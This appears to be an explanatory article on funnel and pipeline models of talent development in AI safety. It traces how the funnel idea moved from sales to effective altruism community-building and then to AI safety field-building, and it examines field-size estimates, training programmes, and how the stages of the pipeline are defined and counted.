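# Funnel and pipeline models of talent development in AI safety

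## What the models say and the field they describe

Funnel and pipeline models describe how people come to work in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing very large harm. Both divide the process into steps. Someone hears about the risks, reads more, takes a course, trains under a mentor and finds a job, and some people drop out at every step. The funnel model came from sales, where it tracks buyers, and the pipeline model has a long history in debates about the supply of scientists and engineers. In AI safety, the people who use them are mostly field-builders, whose job is to increase the number, skill or coordination of people in the field rather than do its research or policy work themselves.

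### The work and the people who do it

Technical researchers study and modify AI systems. Some trace the computations inside a model to learn how it produces its outputs (interpretability), and some test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations). Others look for training methods that make a system do what its developers intend (alignment), or for safeguards that would work even if the system didn't (control).

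Governance is a looser category. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Żurek, 2026), it includes legal and policy research, lobbying, compliance work and drafting internal policies at AI companies. Many of these jobs are tied to a place. Work on American policy usually means spending a lot of time in Washington, and work on European Union policy probably means living in Brussels. Some government posts also require citizenship or a security clearance.

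Research and policy organisations also need people to run them. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, hiring and events. Field-builders split this work into "hard ops", such as finance and law, which a competent outsider can do, and "soft ops", such as managing a research programme, where employers want someone who already knows the field. Grantmakers decide which projects get money, and Żurek cites a figure of only 30 to 60 of them worldwide. A person who works mainly in operations, management, programme-running or founding is called a generalist. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* (2026), a field-builder's map of the routes in, lists as one problem that many people do not know what a generalist is or whether they should be one.

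Nobody has a good count of all these people. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, raised an earlier estimate of 300 full-time equivalents to about 400 (two half-time workers count as one). A later guide to field-building careers, 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, gives a few dozen full-time workers for 2017 and over a thousand for 2025. Adding up staff organisation by organisation gives a similar total for 2025, with roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. There is no dependable figure for 2026. Żurek looked for one in late April without success and added it to a list of things that should be published.

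Some estimates are larger. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, puts the number of people working "to make AI go well" at only a few thousand. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that the number working on misalignment (the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend) is in the "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He bases this on his knowledge of the organisations rather than a count.

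Much of the gap probably comes from differences in who is counted. A tally of staff at self-described AI safety organisations leaves out university researchers who work on the same problems under another label. It can also include people at broad institutes who spend only part of their time on them. The lower figures are hard to reconcile with 80,000 Hours' report that nearly 1,000 of BlueDot's former students now have full-time AI safety roles. If the whole field had only a little over a thousand people, almost all of them would have taken one provider's courses, which is implausible. Probably the field is bigger than the tallies suggest and the BlueDot figure also uses a broader definition of an AI safety role. "Low thousands" is a reasonable working figure for 2026, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

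### Programmes and organisations

The programmes that bring people in differ mainly in how much they ask of a participant and how hard they are to get into.

| Kind of programme | What it does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University group | Students run reading groups, talks and retreats for other students | Harvard's AI Safety Student Team |
| Introductory course | Newcomers read and discuss the main arguments over days or weeks | BlueDot Impact's online courses |
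| Bootcamp | People who can already program learn machine learning at speed | Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) |
| Fellowship | A selective, time-limited and usually mentored programme prepares people for jobs in the field, often with pay | MATS |
| Career adviser | Advisers help students and professionals find roles that suit them | 80,000 Hours |

BlueDot Impact has existed since 2021. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours each, and it also makes grants to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field. MATS, a leading research fellowship, began as a part-time project of Stanford students. 80,000 Hours publishes career guides and a podcast, runs a job board, and advises people one to one.

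The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the effective altruism movement's conferences and helps its student groups. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and AI safety drew many of its early recruits from it. A mentorship programme for organisers of AI safety groups began in CEA's Groups Team and then moved to Kairos, an organisation that launched with the stated aim of "strengthening the early career talent pipeline". Kairos (2026) dates its founding to mid-2024. It now supports university groups through its Pathfinder programme and runs SPAR, a remote scheme that pairs beginners with research mentors. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, jointly run the Generator Residency for generalists. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and announced later that year that it had raised $50 million.

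Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, and Żurek guesses that it supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field. Asya Bergal works on its "capacity building" team, which is roughly its name for field-building, and writes in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that the team has 11 staff and gave more than $150 million in 2025. The team has funded MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, CEA, Kairos and a number of university groups. This matters when weighing evidence about the funnel, because nearly all of it comes from organisations that run the programmes or from the funder that pays for them. They are best placed to collect the data, but they also have a stake in the findings.

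### The vocabulary, with an example

Suppose that 200 people finish an introductory course. Within a year 50 of them complete a fellowship, and a year after that 30 of the 50 have full-time jobs in AI safety. (The numbers are invented.)

A stage is a defined state that a person can be in, such as having finished the course, having completed the fellowship, or holding the job, with a rule for who counts as being in it. The conversion rate is the share of people in one stage who reach the next within a stated time. If 200 people finish the course, 50 of them complete the fellowship, and 30 of those get the job, the conversion rates are 25% and 60%. The drop-off, or leak, is the share who don't reach the next stage in that time, here 75% and 40%. It doesn't distinguish between someone who lost interest, someone whom every fellowship turned down, and someone who left to do a doctorate and will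 be back in five years.

A funnel model starts with the people a recruiter has reached and counts how many remain. A pipeline model describes the same flow from the employer's side. It covers how many jobs of each kind need filling and whether trained people are arriving to fill them.

Suppose employers in the example had 45 openings, 30 for junior researchers and 15 for experienced research managers. The former fellows fill all the junior posts, but 20 fellows are left without a job and the management posts stay empty. A recruiter looking only at the funnel sees a 40% leak after the fellowship and may conclude that the training is poor or that the fellows need help with interviews, while an employer sees a shortage of managers. If the fellowship doubled in size the next year and employers again had 30 junior openings, the field would gain no more people than before, and more fellows would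 be left without a job.

A bottleneck is the stage or resource whose expansion would add most to the final output. In this example, it is the supply of experienced managers. The largest drop-off is between the course and the fellowship, but getting more people across that gap would add nothing to the final output while junior jobs remain fixed at 30. A funnel on its own can therefore locate the largest drop-off but can't identify the bottleneck.

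The example is highly simplified, but it resembles what Żurek describes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is a pipeline analysis in that it examines whether employers can hire for each type of job in the field. It concludes that young researchers are plentiful (fellowships alone should produce 2,000 or more people in 2026), while senior researchers and experienced operations staff are scarce.

Field-builders use these words loosely. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* uses "pipeline" for the whole journey, "funnels" for the channels through which people first hear of AI safety, such as podcasts and student groups, and "leak" for stages "functioning below their best level". Calling a stage a leak in this sense is a judgement about quality and needn't involve a number. 80,000 Hours uses "pipeline" to mean a well-marked career route, and says that research and policy have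 one but field-building does not. When "funnel" or "pipeline" appears, it therefore helps to check whether the writer is asking who is left or whether supply meets need.

### Describing, counting and deciding

People use these models to describe how newcomers enter the field, to count them, and to decide what to fund. Each use depends on different assumptions, so an objection can undermine one without affecting the others.

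A pipeline model describes the field accurately only if its stages match the routes people take. An early attempt, *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline*, which its makers called a rough draft, arranged programmes from left to right, from learning the basics towards professional research, and drew programmes taller if they could take more participants. A commenter soon objected that it left out universities, although most AI safety researchers do their junior research with a professor, and their professional-level research usually as part of a research master's or a doctorate. The commenter also kept meeting undergraduates who thought they would probably have to drop out to do this work. The author then added a note about academic programmes. The exchange shows that a description can mislead the people it is meant to guide.

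Some careers fit the funnel model better than others. Among the career stories that Bergal collected, Adam's fits closely. He joined a reading group run by Harvard's student team, met a researcher at one of the group's retreats, applied to MATS, and stayed on at the organisation where he did it. Rachel, in the same collection, started an effective altruism group at her university, helped to run retreats and a conference, took time off to study AI safety, decided against research, worked as a web developer, and later founded a conference on AI. She also ended up working in the field, but it is hard to say which stage of the funnel she was in at any given time.

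A model used only to count people can have crude stages, as long as the rule for each stage is clear and stays the same. In practice the rule is often unclear. BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. 80,000 Hours says the courses have reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000, or about 14%, now hold full-time AI safety roles. These figures are compatible, because graduates are a smaller group than people reached, an impactful role may not be a full-time AI safety role, and the two figures cover different periods. Comparing either percentage with another programme's is not meaningful without checking who was counted, what counted as a role, and when.

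Funding decisions are the most demanding use of pipeline models, because a funder needs to know what would change if the money were spent. Pipeline language is common in these decisions. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*, a grant notice, gives the purpose of an $886,285 grant as "to improve the talent pipeline for the field of AI safety". The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, notes that only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety group, treats this as a gap in the pipeline, and looks for students to fill it. That count doesn't show whether a new group at another university would bring in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

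80,000 Hours makes the same step explicitly. It takes the nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni in the field, supposes that the courses made each of them only around 10% more likely to join, and credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. The 10% is meant to be modest, but it is an assumption, and the result is proportional to it. At 2%, the credit would fall to about 20 careers.

Bergal's team has tried to measure influence more directly. In 2023 it surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes, and asked them to name the four things that had mostly shaped their careers, without offering a list. Some 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came up most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the effective altruism conferences (12%). This is better evidence for a funding decision than a headcount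 of alumni, because people named their influences unprompted. But the survey was not aimed at people who attended the same reading groups and then did something else, so it yields no conversion rate for any of these programmes. Respondents could also only guess at what they would have done without them.

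## How the funnel idea reached AI safety

The funnel began as advice to salesmen. In *Bond Salesmanship*, a manual from 1924, William W. Townsend told them to imagine pressing a broad set of facts through a funnel until the customer was looking favourably at just one. He combined this image with an older formula in which a customer moves from attention to interest, desire and finally action. Townsend's funnel narrowed one customer's attention, while the modern version shows the number of customers shrinking at each stage. Many people hear of a product, some look into it, and a few buy.

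A charity that raises money can use the modern version almost unchanged. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors, planned its 2018 marketing around three stages: people hear of GiveWell and visit its website, visitors donate, and donors keep up or increase their giving. Because donations are measured in money, GiveWell could also estimate what its marketing was worth. It spent about $200,000 and a lot of staff time on new outreach in 2017, and its best estimate of the extra donations was $2.5 million to $5.9 million. CEA applied the same model to community building, where results have no such obvious unit.

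### CEA's circles and funnel

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had published several simple models of how its community worked by 1 May 2018, when it sent out *CEA update, May 2018*. *The Funnel Model* takes two lessons from business. The first is that different stages call for different work. An interesting blog may bring in visitors, but someone about to buy needs last-minute worries answered and an easy way to pay. The second is that a business with a slick payment page but no visitors should work on the earlier stages of the funnel. CEA wanted to apply these lessons by choosing an audience for each of its projects and finding the parts of the process that were going badly.

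CEA took the funnel's stages from *The Concentric Circles model*, a companion piece that groups people by "engagement". Engagement combines how well people know and like the movement's ideas, how much of their own resources they devote to acting on those ideas, and how much time they spend with the community. CEA thought these were highly correlated and that engagement couldn't be defined precisely. The table shows the six circles alongside the projects that *The Funnel Model* lists for moving people inwards.

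| Circle | What CEA expects of someone in it | Typical evidence | How CEA helps people move to the next circle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audience | Might like the ideas but has not yet engaged with them | None | Newsletter and local groups, though this was not a focus |
| Followers | Understand some core ideas and find them plausible, but don't act on them | A couple of hours of reading or one or two local events | Local groups, giving pledges, locally run conferences, online content |
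| Participants | Understand the core ideas well and want to act on them | A couple of days' involvement, or a trial pledge to give | The main conferences, internships |
| Contributors | Know the core ideas in detail and will make significant sacrifices | Weeks or months' involvement, such as running a local group | Grants, small events, individual coaching |
| Core | Understand most of the ideas and have devoted most of their resources to them | A career at a sympathetic organisation, or one chosen in order to donate | Events for leaders, but no direct attempt to change who leads |
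| Leadership | Match the core in understanding and devotion, and lead major organisations or the movement's thinking | A leading role | |

The steps are very unequal. Becoming a follower takes an afternoon, while going from contributor to core usually means reorganising a career.

*Models of Community Building*, CEA's overview of the whole set of models, describes the circles as the funnel seen from above. The circles only provide labels, and the funnel adds the goal of moving people inwards.

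That goal needs its own defence, because CEA was clear that engagement isn't the same as impact. Its example was Bill Gates, who has probably done more good than nearly everyone in the movement but has little to do with the community, and so falls outside the core. CEA's defence rested on another of its models, which treats a person's impact as a product:

impact = resources × dedication × realisation

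Resources are a person's money, skills and connections. Dedication is the proportion of these that goes to helping others, and realisation is how efficiently the person uses that proportion. Dedication is part of engagement by definition, and CEA thought that knowing the ideas and the community probably improved realisation too. The same is not true of resources, which CEA thought varied the most. If two equally efficient people both raise their dedication from 10% to 50%, but one has a hundred times the resources of the other, the gain from that person is a hundred times larger. So who moves inwards can matter much more than how many people do.

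This helps to explain why CEA said it was focusing on the step from contributors to core. It believed that many contributors were already willing and able to work full-time on pressing problems, and it wanted to help them gain the skills and contacts they needed. According to *CEA's 2018 strategy* (2018), Open Philanthropy was by then granting hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and CEA judged that the movement lacked very talented people more than it lacked money. It thought that a few such people might achieve many orders of magnitude more than the average.

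CEA used the funnel to plan both 2018 and 2019, according to *Fundraising 2019*, its appeal to donors. In 2018 it made 22 grants for community building, funded 22 other projects, and ran retreats for local organisers, AI researchers and people interested in operations. After the operations retreat, CEA hired two people who it thought would have been unlikely to join otherwise.

The priority soon shifted. *CEA update, July 2018* (2018) reports that staff were already discussing support for a broader group of newcomers, and the 2019 plan added participants. In *CEA's plans for 2021*, the organisation aimed its recruitment at student groups, because young people tend to have free time, flexible plans and open minds. CEA could use the funnel to state any of these priorities, but it chose them because of its beliefs about talent, money and students. CEA still uses the model, and reported growth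 of 20–25% in every tier of its "engagement funnel" in the first year of its 2025–26 strategy.

CEA also noted that the analogy is flawed because customers mostly don't deal with one another, while community members affect how involved others become. It concluded that people at every stage needed an accurate understanding of effective altruism, since they would be passing it on. In a simple funnel, the conversion rate at each stage doesn't depend on the people at other stages, so doubling the number of people at the top doubles the number at the bottom. But if members influence one another, many confused newcomers could make committed members less likely to stay, and a few impressive veterans could make everyone else more likely to stay.

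### A funnel for student groups

CEA published a more practical version for student organisers, *A Model of an EA Group*. In it, people enter the funnel when they first hear of effective altruism. They can drop out at any stage ("leakage") or leave from the bottom as deeply engaged people with high-impact careers. In between, organisers meet them for coffee, run discussion groups and socials, help them plan careers and bring them to conferences. The writer calls the stages "somewhat arbitrary" and says other divisions might work as well.

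An organiser's scarcest resource is time. In the time it takes to convince one newcomer that effective altruism might be reasonable, the organiser could work out a detailed career plan with a committed member. The writer therefore accepts that prioritising inevitably causes leakage, and would rather a few people went all the way through the funnel than everyone moved one stage.

If only final careers matter, an organiser does better to take two people to the end of the funnel than to move ten people forward by one stage. But people who stop halfway may donate, tell friends or come back years later, which makes the choice less obvious. Nash (2019) raised this kind of objection to CEA's funnel in *Community vs network*, and Agarwalla and Khandelwal proposed an alternative to the funnel.

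The writer doesn't apply the rule everywhere. A large group might concentrate on people already well into the funnel, while a new group, which has hardly any such members, might concentrate on people early in it. CEA's worry about mutual influence also has a practical version. If discussions are too advanced, newcomers feel out of place, and if they are too basic, experienced members get bored and leave. The suggested remedy is to run separate activities for the two, which keeps the stages apart.

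The writer suggests judging a group's success by counting the members who have, or intend to have, careers in the areas that 80,000 Hours prioritised. Organisers can also count smaller things along the way, such as introductory books given out, but aiming for those numbers can make them useless as measures, since a group could hand out plenty of books to people who don't want them. In both CEA's version and the one EA Funds hosts, the writer names as a "large limitation" that pushing people with the highest potential through the funnel works to some extent against an inclusive and diverse community.

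Other student organisers were using the same language. *Harvard EA's 2018–19 Vision* proposed looking for dedication and relevant knowledge in early outreach, partly by targeting subjects that had produced many committed members, such as philosophy and computer science. Reliability and other traits could wait for later stages. But the plan also allowed people to meet the ideas in any order. In this plan, at least, the funnel was mainly a way to decide what to look for in people and when.

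### From community to field

CEA already ranked AI as probably the most significant of the known existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. But its 2018 strategy was to build a community of capable people who could switch problems as they learned more, rather than a workforce for AI safety. CEA reasoned that AI strategists, policymakers and technical safety researchers would be the most useful people if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, was less than ten years away, but it thought this unlikely. If there was more time, it expected more benefit from a flexible community, which it considered itself especially well placed to build. CEA did not want to fix in advance what members would work on, so commitment to the community was a sensible end point for its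 funnel.

*Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* describes a different design. People would still hear about effective altruism and learn more, much as in CEA's funnel, but they would then connect with people and organisations in whatever field suited them. The aim would no longer be a job at an "EA organisation". AI safety came to work roughly this way.

Around 2020, newcomers to an AI safety reading group in Cambridge, England, often couldn't follow the discussions and didn't come back, while experienced members kept having to explain the basics. Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university, compiled a structured curriculum. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, ran a first seminar course on it in early 2021 and a second that summer, with 168 participants. The organisers took the format from an existing effective altruism seminar programme and later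 founded BlueDot Impact. The readings in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* include the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computing power tend to be the most effective, and a forecast of when AGI might arrive. Like the seminars it copied, the course mainly taught participants why a problem mattered, and they had to learn machine learning elsewhere.

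The course filled a gap in the middle of the funnel. Effective altruists had been promoting AI safety for years, so many people were interested, but few had anywhere to go next except scattered blog posts and conversations with busy researchers. Bootcamps such as MLAB and mentored programmes such as MATS then offered further steps. CEA's point about mutual influence also applied, because the number of newcomers the course could admit depended partly on how many people had already taken it. The first round of the Cambridge course trained leaders of other AI safety groups to teach later rounds, and the organisers expected a shortage of qualified discussion leaders to limit the third round.

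Some people led both effective altruism groups and AI alignment groups. The moderator of *Community building in effective altruism (panel discussion)*, held at a conference in Boston in 2023, was a student who led Stanford's AI alignment group and had previously led its effective altruism group. One panellist had co-founded the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

"Pipeline" was a common word in AI safety by then. For *Interviews on improving the AI safety pipeline*, an interviewer asked researchers and programme organisers what the field needed and found little agreement. The people most involved in the field did seem enthusiastic about the Cambridge course. Many also wanted the field to grow, but the interviewer warned against giving this much weight, because growth was almost bound to be popular when so many people were trying to get in. The sample also wasn't random and left out most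 of the very senior people. One commenter had a deeper worry, that newcomers who are told what to work on won't produce the new approaches alignment needs, and that most people who are told to think for themselves come up with fairly predictable ideas. Selling doesn't involve this problem, because customers don't need to be original.

CEA's circles ranked people by engagement, but the early chart in *A visualization of some orgs in the AI safety pipeline* ranked programmes by the level of research they prepared people for. When a reader asked whether its first stage, "Learning the Basics", included machine learning, one of the chart's makers replied that it covered only the basics of AI safety. They said the chart left out machine learning, a partly separate skill, and that the reality was much more complicated than a single dimension could show. CEA could treat its three kinds of engagement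 as one because it expected them to rise together. There is less reason to expect programming ability and knowledge of the arguments about AI risk to do so.

### The three-phase account

Acelas (2025), in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, tells the history of the whole field. He wanted to know whether people could repeat what he saw as its success for other problems that rapid AI progress might create. He offers a "naive explanation" in three phases and asks readers what it is missing.

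The first phase, before 2016, was conceptual. Work such as Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that the problem mattered and suggested what to do about it. From about 2016 to 2021, some of the people behind that work and their keenest supporters started doing the research and running organisations. Acelas grants that much of what they did before large language models may have had little direct impact, but says it gave them skills, contacts and experience of running programmes. He calls the phase from 2022 onwards "talent conversion". AI was attracting wide attention, and the field already had its arguments and a community that could turn interested people into workers through MATS, BlueDot and the safety teams at AI companies.

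Unlike a funnel, which tracks a person's progress, these phases track the development of a field, which matters to anyone copying the method. Someone who became convinced of the risks in 2014 could read the arguments but could not yet take the Cambridge course or apply to MATS. According to Acelas, a new field therefore needs a public case for the work, a base of early practitioners, and many people already inclined to join. AI safety could draw those people from effective altruism, but another field might have to find its own source.

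The account is plausible, but it explains a single case in hindsight. Acelas doesn't compare AI safety with a field that took the same steps and failed to grow. Public interest in AI also surged just as the third phase began, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from the earlier preparation. The boundaries between the phases are loose too, and MATS appears as an example of both later phases.

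A commenter rejected the premise, writing that the alignment community still had significantly fewer than 1,000 people worldwide and that this was no success. A reply, apparently from Acelas, compared it with research on AI sentience, where probably fewer than 100 people worked and would be delighted to reach 1,000. The commenter's figure is reasonable for technical alignment alone, though too low for AI safety as a whole. But the disagreement is mostly about what counts as success, since a field can grow quickly from almost nothing and still be far too small for its problem. Acelas's account might explain the growth, but it can't show that the field grew enough.

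### A job as the end point

CEA's funnel and the AI safety version differ most in what counts as reaching the end. CEA's core was made up of people committed to effective altruism, whether they worked for a sympathetic organisation or earned money to give away. The student-group version had already moved towards careers, but the goal was still to have deeply engaged people in them. In AI safety, the usual test is whether someone works in the field. *2022 AI Alignment Course* (2024), a retrospective on a later round of the course that began in Cambridge, reports as its headline result that the share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% to 37%.

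A job is much easier to observe than a commitment, which makes programmes easier to evaluate. Counting jobs also changes who is included. An engineer who takes a safety post at an AI company is now a success even if they have no interest in effective altruism, while a donor who pays for ten such posts isn't counted, though they would have belonged to CEA's core.

It also introduces a limit that CEA's funnel lacked. A community can accept another committed member without a vacancy, but a job requires an opening and, for most newcomers, someone with time to supervise them.

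## What counts as a stage

A job is fairly easy to recognise as the end of the AI safety pipeline, but the stages before it are harder to define. Roman Ross set out a full sequence of them in his 2026 overview of the field's talent pipelines, which he wrote during the Generator Residency. The residency's first cohort brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for three months. Ross's question at the residency was how to make it as easy as possible for people to do good work in AI safety, according to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*.

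The overview began as Ross's personal checklist of useful field-building tasks, which he also turned into an interactive website. He asks readers to imagine being an undergraduate, a doctoral student or a mid-career professional, and notice where they would get lost. Many people in the field agree about some of the "leaks" he lists, but others are speculation by people he knows who have run or completed programmes. He mostly declines to say how large the leaks are or how easy they would be to fix.

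### From first discovery to a job

At the first discovery stage, a person has come across the idea that advanced AI might be catastrophic, perhaps through a YouTube channel, a book, a protest or a friend, and knows only what they have happened to see or hear. To go further, they need someone or something to direct them to a course, an adviser or a group. According to Ross, the main leak here is that podcasts, films and news stories often interest people without directing them to any of these. He suggests asking the creators to mention 80,000 Hours or something similar. He also thinks that technical language on forums puts newcomers off, and that people in the field rarely encourage their friends to try it.

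Someone can stop at this stage and still be useful. Ross wants the public to care enough about the risks to vote on them, and he wants people with clever objections to correct the field's mistakes. Protesters against AI companies may never want a research job, but they could help build support for regulation. Ross wonders whether they need a separate pipeline. A funnel that ends in a job would count all these people as drop-off.

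The serious concern stage begins when a person considers working on AI safety full-time. By then they know a fair amount about the risks and have a view on how worried to be. Ross thinks many people need a further push, such as a conference, a retreat or a group of friends who take the problem seriously. The main leak is people who never attend an event. He doesn't know why, but suggests running more events for more varied groups.

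Poor advice can also delay people at this point. Some of Ross's friends took longer to learn about AI safety because a mentor on a BlueDot course didn't give them good advice about where to go next. They did carry on, so this leak only delayed them.

People in the upskilling stage are committed but can't yet do the job. Young people mostly lack experience, while mid-career professionals lack knowledge of the field. Mentored programmes in research, policy or journalism help fill these gaps, as do study grants. Many programmes accept few applicants, and some of those they reject get discouraged and stop applying. Ross would send beginners to BlueDot, SPAR or ARENA (a machine learning bootcamp) before MATS, where an applicant with no other experience has little chance. Many programmes already give this kind of advice, and a commenter on the overview had seen organisations include courses and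 other resources in their rejection letters.

At the job decision stage, people have relevant skills and are choosing what kind of work to do, with help from career guides, mentors and advisers. Ross worries that people who commit to one type of job are less likely to leave it. He also describes "fellowship hopping", in which people take one fellowship after another instead of a job. He finds this confusing, because most of them are applying for jobs, which are hard to get.

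That makes "decision" an odd name for the stage, because applicants decide where to apply but employers decide whom to hire. Another commenter pointed out that if 300 to 500 people apply for each position, an organisation can pick the best one and turn away several who are about as capable. Some of those turned away eventually work in other fields because they need a job.

The last stage is work, which Ross divides into roles, explaining how each might reduce the risks. For example, lobbyists could win regulation, and operations staff could make their colleagues more productive. He is more cautious about technical research because he thinks the top few per cent of researchers produce most of the value, which leaves it unclear how much another average researcher would add. He names no leaks after people start work, so his pipeline doesn't account for someone who takes a job and quits a year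 later.

### Four rules for sorting people

Ross uses different tests for different stages. Discovery depends on what a person has come across, serious concern depends on what they believe, the job decision depends on what they can do, and work depends on what they contribute. A person belongs in the upskilling stage if they care about the risks but lack the skills, so that stage combines two tests. People don't necessarily pass these tests in order.

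One commenter on the overview went through the stages in a different order, applying for a job before taking an introductory course. They had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years when they saw a grantmaking job at Coefficient Giving on LinkedIn. They asked a former classmate who worked there about it, applied, and were rejected for an obvious lack of background in the field. They then worked through the resources the classmate had sent and eventually completed their first BlueDot course.

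A field-builder could use any of four rules to assign people to stages. Under an activity rule, a person's stage depends on what they have done, such as finishing a course. Under a belief rule, it depends on how seriously they take the risks and whether they intend to work on them. Under a skill rule, it depends on the work they could do now, and under a contribution rule, on what their work adds to the field.

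Activity is the easiest of these to record, so organisations often use it as a proxy for the others. CEA's current engagement tiers, successors to its concentric circles, are an example. In *CEA is growing again*, Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) describe people in the "Committing to Impact" tier as starting to take substantial actions based on effective altruist principles, but people qualify mainly by attending an EA Global conference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attendance isn't itself a commitment. They use it because the conference's admission standard is similar to their idea of who belongs in the tier.

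CEA counts anyone who qualifies for a later tier in the earlier ones too. Its 2025 totals (roughly 58,000 people exploring, 10,000 actively involved and 4,900 committing) would therefore narrow even if nobody had moved from one tier to the next. CEA also reclassifies everyone each year, so a committed person who skips the conference and only clicks on a link in the newsletter drops back to the exploring tier.

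The tier above these instead requires a person to have used CEA's programmes in the previous three years and to hold a high-impact job, which CEA judges from LinkedIn. About 30% of this tier's growth in 2025 came from professionals who already had such jobs and were engaging with CEA for the first time. Their arrival is some evidence of CEA's reach, but they hadn't moved through a funnel to get their jobs. Li and colleagues say the model is for following broad trends and will often be wrong about individuals.

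Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* provides some evidence on how well activity tracks the other rules. It compared group memberships, activities and self-rated engagement among 2,513 effective altruists. People who rated themselves as more engaged also tended to do more, which gives some support for using activity as a proxy. However, the questionnaire gave attending EA Global as an example of "considerable" engagement, so part of the connection was built into the question. That example also made it harder for equally committed people to qualify if they lived far from London or San Francisco, where the conferences were more frequent.

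Rules that sound alike can also pick out very different groups. CEA has defined an engaged effective altruist as someone who takes significant actions motivated by the movement's principles. A commenter on *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention* noted that over half of the survey's respondents met this definition, while only about 10% worked for an effective altruist organisation. A retention figure for one group could be quite misleading if applied to the other.

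In its 2022 census of local groups, CEA asked organisers to estimate how many members had both spent at least 100 hours on effective altruist content and taken some significant action. *Growth and engagement in EA groups* reports that most types of group had more of these engaged members than regular attendees, but university and virtual groups tended to have fewer. Counting only regular attendees would therefore have missed many engaged members in a national group, and would probably have overestimated engagement in a student group.

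Belief and skill are harder to record. Field-builders mostly have to ask people what they believe, and someone applying to a fellowship has a reason to sound concerned about AI risk. Employers can test skills, but different careers need different ones, so a single scale of readiness would make little sense. 80,000 Hours suggests that a future researcher might take classes in machine learning, while someone aiming for policy might study economics and political science and volunteer on a political campaign.

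Contribution is the stage closest to what field-builders care about, but even deciding who is doing the work takes some guessing. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* uses guesses for the fraction of each non-technical organisation's staff who focused on AI safety. A commenter asked why the count included Google DeepMind but left out other AI companies with safety teams. Such counts also don't measure how much good the work does, which is harder to judge.

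### Four hard cases

The table applies the rules to four imaginary people.

| Person | By activity | By belief | By skill | By contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine learning PhD student who has never taken a safety course | Has not started | Unknown | Ready for some technical jobs | May already be contributing |
| A fellow with strong skills and little concern about the risks | In upskilling | Has not reached serious concern | Ready for a job | Depends on the research and the next job |
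| Someone in a third consecutive fellowship | Still in upskilling | Probably past serious concern | Possibly ready since the first fellowship | May be contributing without a job |
| A rejected applicant who returns after two years | Dropped out, then came back | May have been concerned throughout | Depends on what they did in between | Probably little before returning |

Suppose the PhD student works on making image-recognition systems harder to fool. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. By that definition, the student could already be an AI safety researcher. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the definition conflicts with some of the ways researchers and organisations in the field think and talk about it. Ross, for example,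 is mainly concerned with existential risk and might not count the student's thesis as AI safety research.

The definition depends on students' aims, which may not match their results. A student who only wants to make a system more accurate might develop a method that safety researchers rely on, while one who is desperate to prevent a catastrophe might produce nothing useful. A rule based on contribution would include the first student regardless of intent.

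There may be many people like this. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates how much academics in neighbouring areas contribute and argues that it is at least the same order of magnitude as the effort by effective altruists. The author is confident that the contribution is notable but has little confidence in the particular estimates, many of which are back-of-the-envelope calculations.

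*AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, lists 646 English-language articles on AI safety with authors at Carnegie Mellon between 2019 and 2024, and 588 with authors at Tsinghua University in Beijing. These figures count articles rather than people, but it seems unlikely that most of the authors came through an introductory course or a fellowship.

Experienced professionals can also look like beginners under an activity rule. *New talent is coming to AI safety* quotes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and operations, who described their move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. Treating someone with that background as a newcomer would hide that they might be ready to manage a team before finishing a first course.

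Ross applies his own stages inconsistently. He describes people in upskilling as committed, but he also says that many people accepted into research programmes don't care much about reducing existential risk, and he counts this as a leak. These fellows are upskilling without the commitment he describes. Ross worries that they will use up mentors' time and then join an AI company instead of a research organisation. He suggests that programmes spend some time on why the risks matter, though he isn't sure this would help and thinks it might do harm.

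There is a reasonable case for selecting fellows partly by belief. After the programme they will have to choose projects without a mentor, and someone who cares about the risks is more likely to look for work that reduces them. But a good safety result is just as useful if its author was mainly interested in the puzzle. Selecting strictly by belief would also encourage applicants to exaggerate their concern, and could shut out the critics Ross hopes to attract. A fellow's concern is probably better evidence of what they will do next than of the value of what they have already done.

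Someone who completes a third fellowship may be counted several times. If three programmes each report a graduate, adding up their reports gives three people instead of one. It is also unclear whether the person is ready for a job. They may have been ready since the first fellowship and waiting for an opening, or they may still lack something employers want. Ross suspects that many fellowship hoppers should train in a different direction from the one fellowships offer. The person may also be doing useful research in the meantime, in which case a contribution rule would place them in the final stage even though they have no job.

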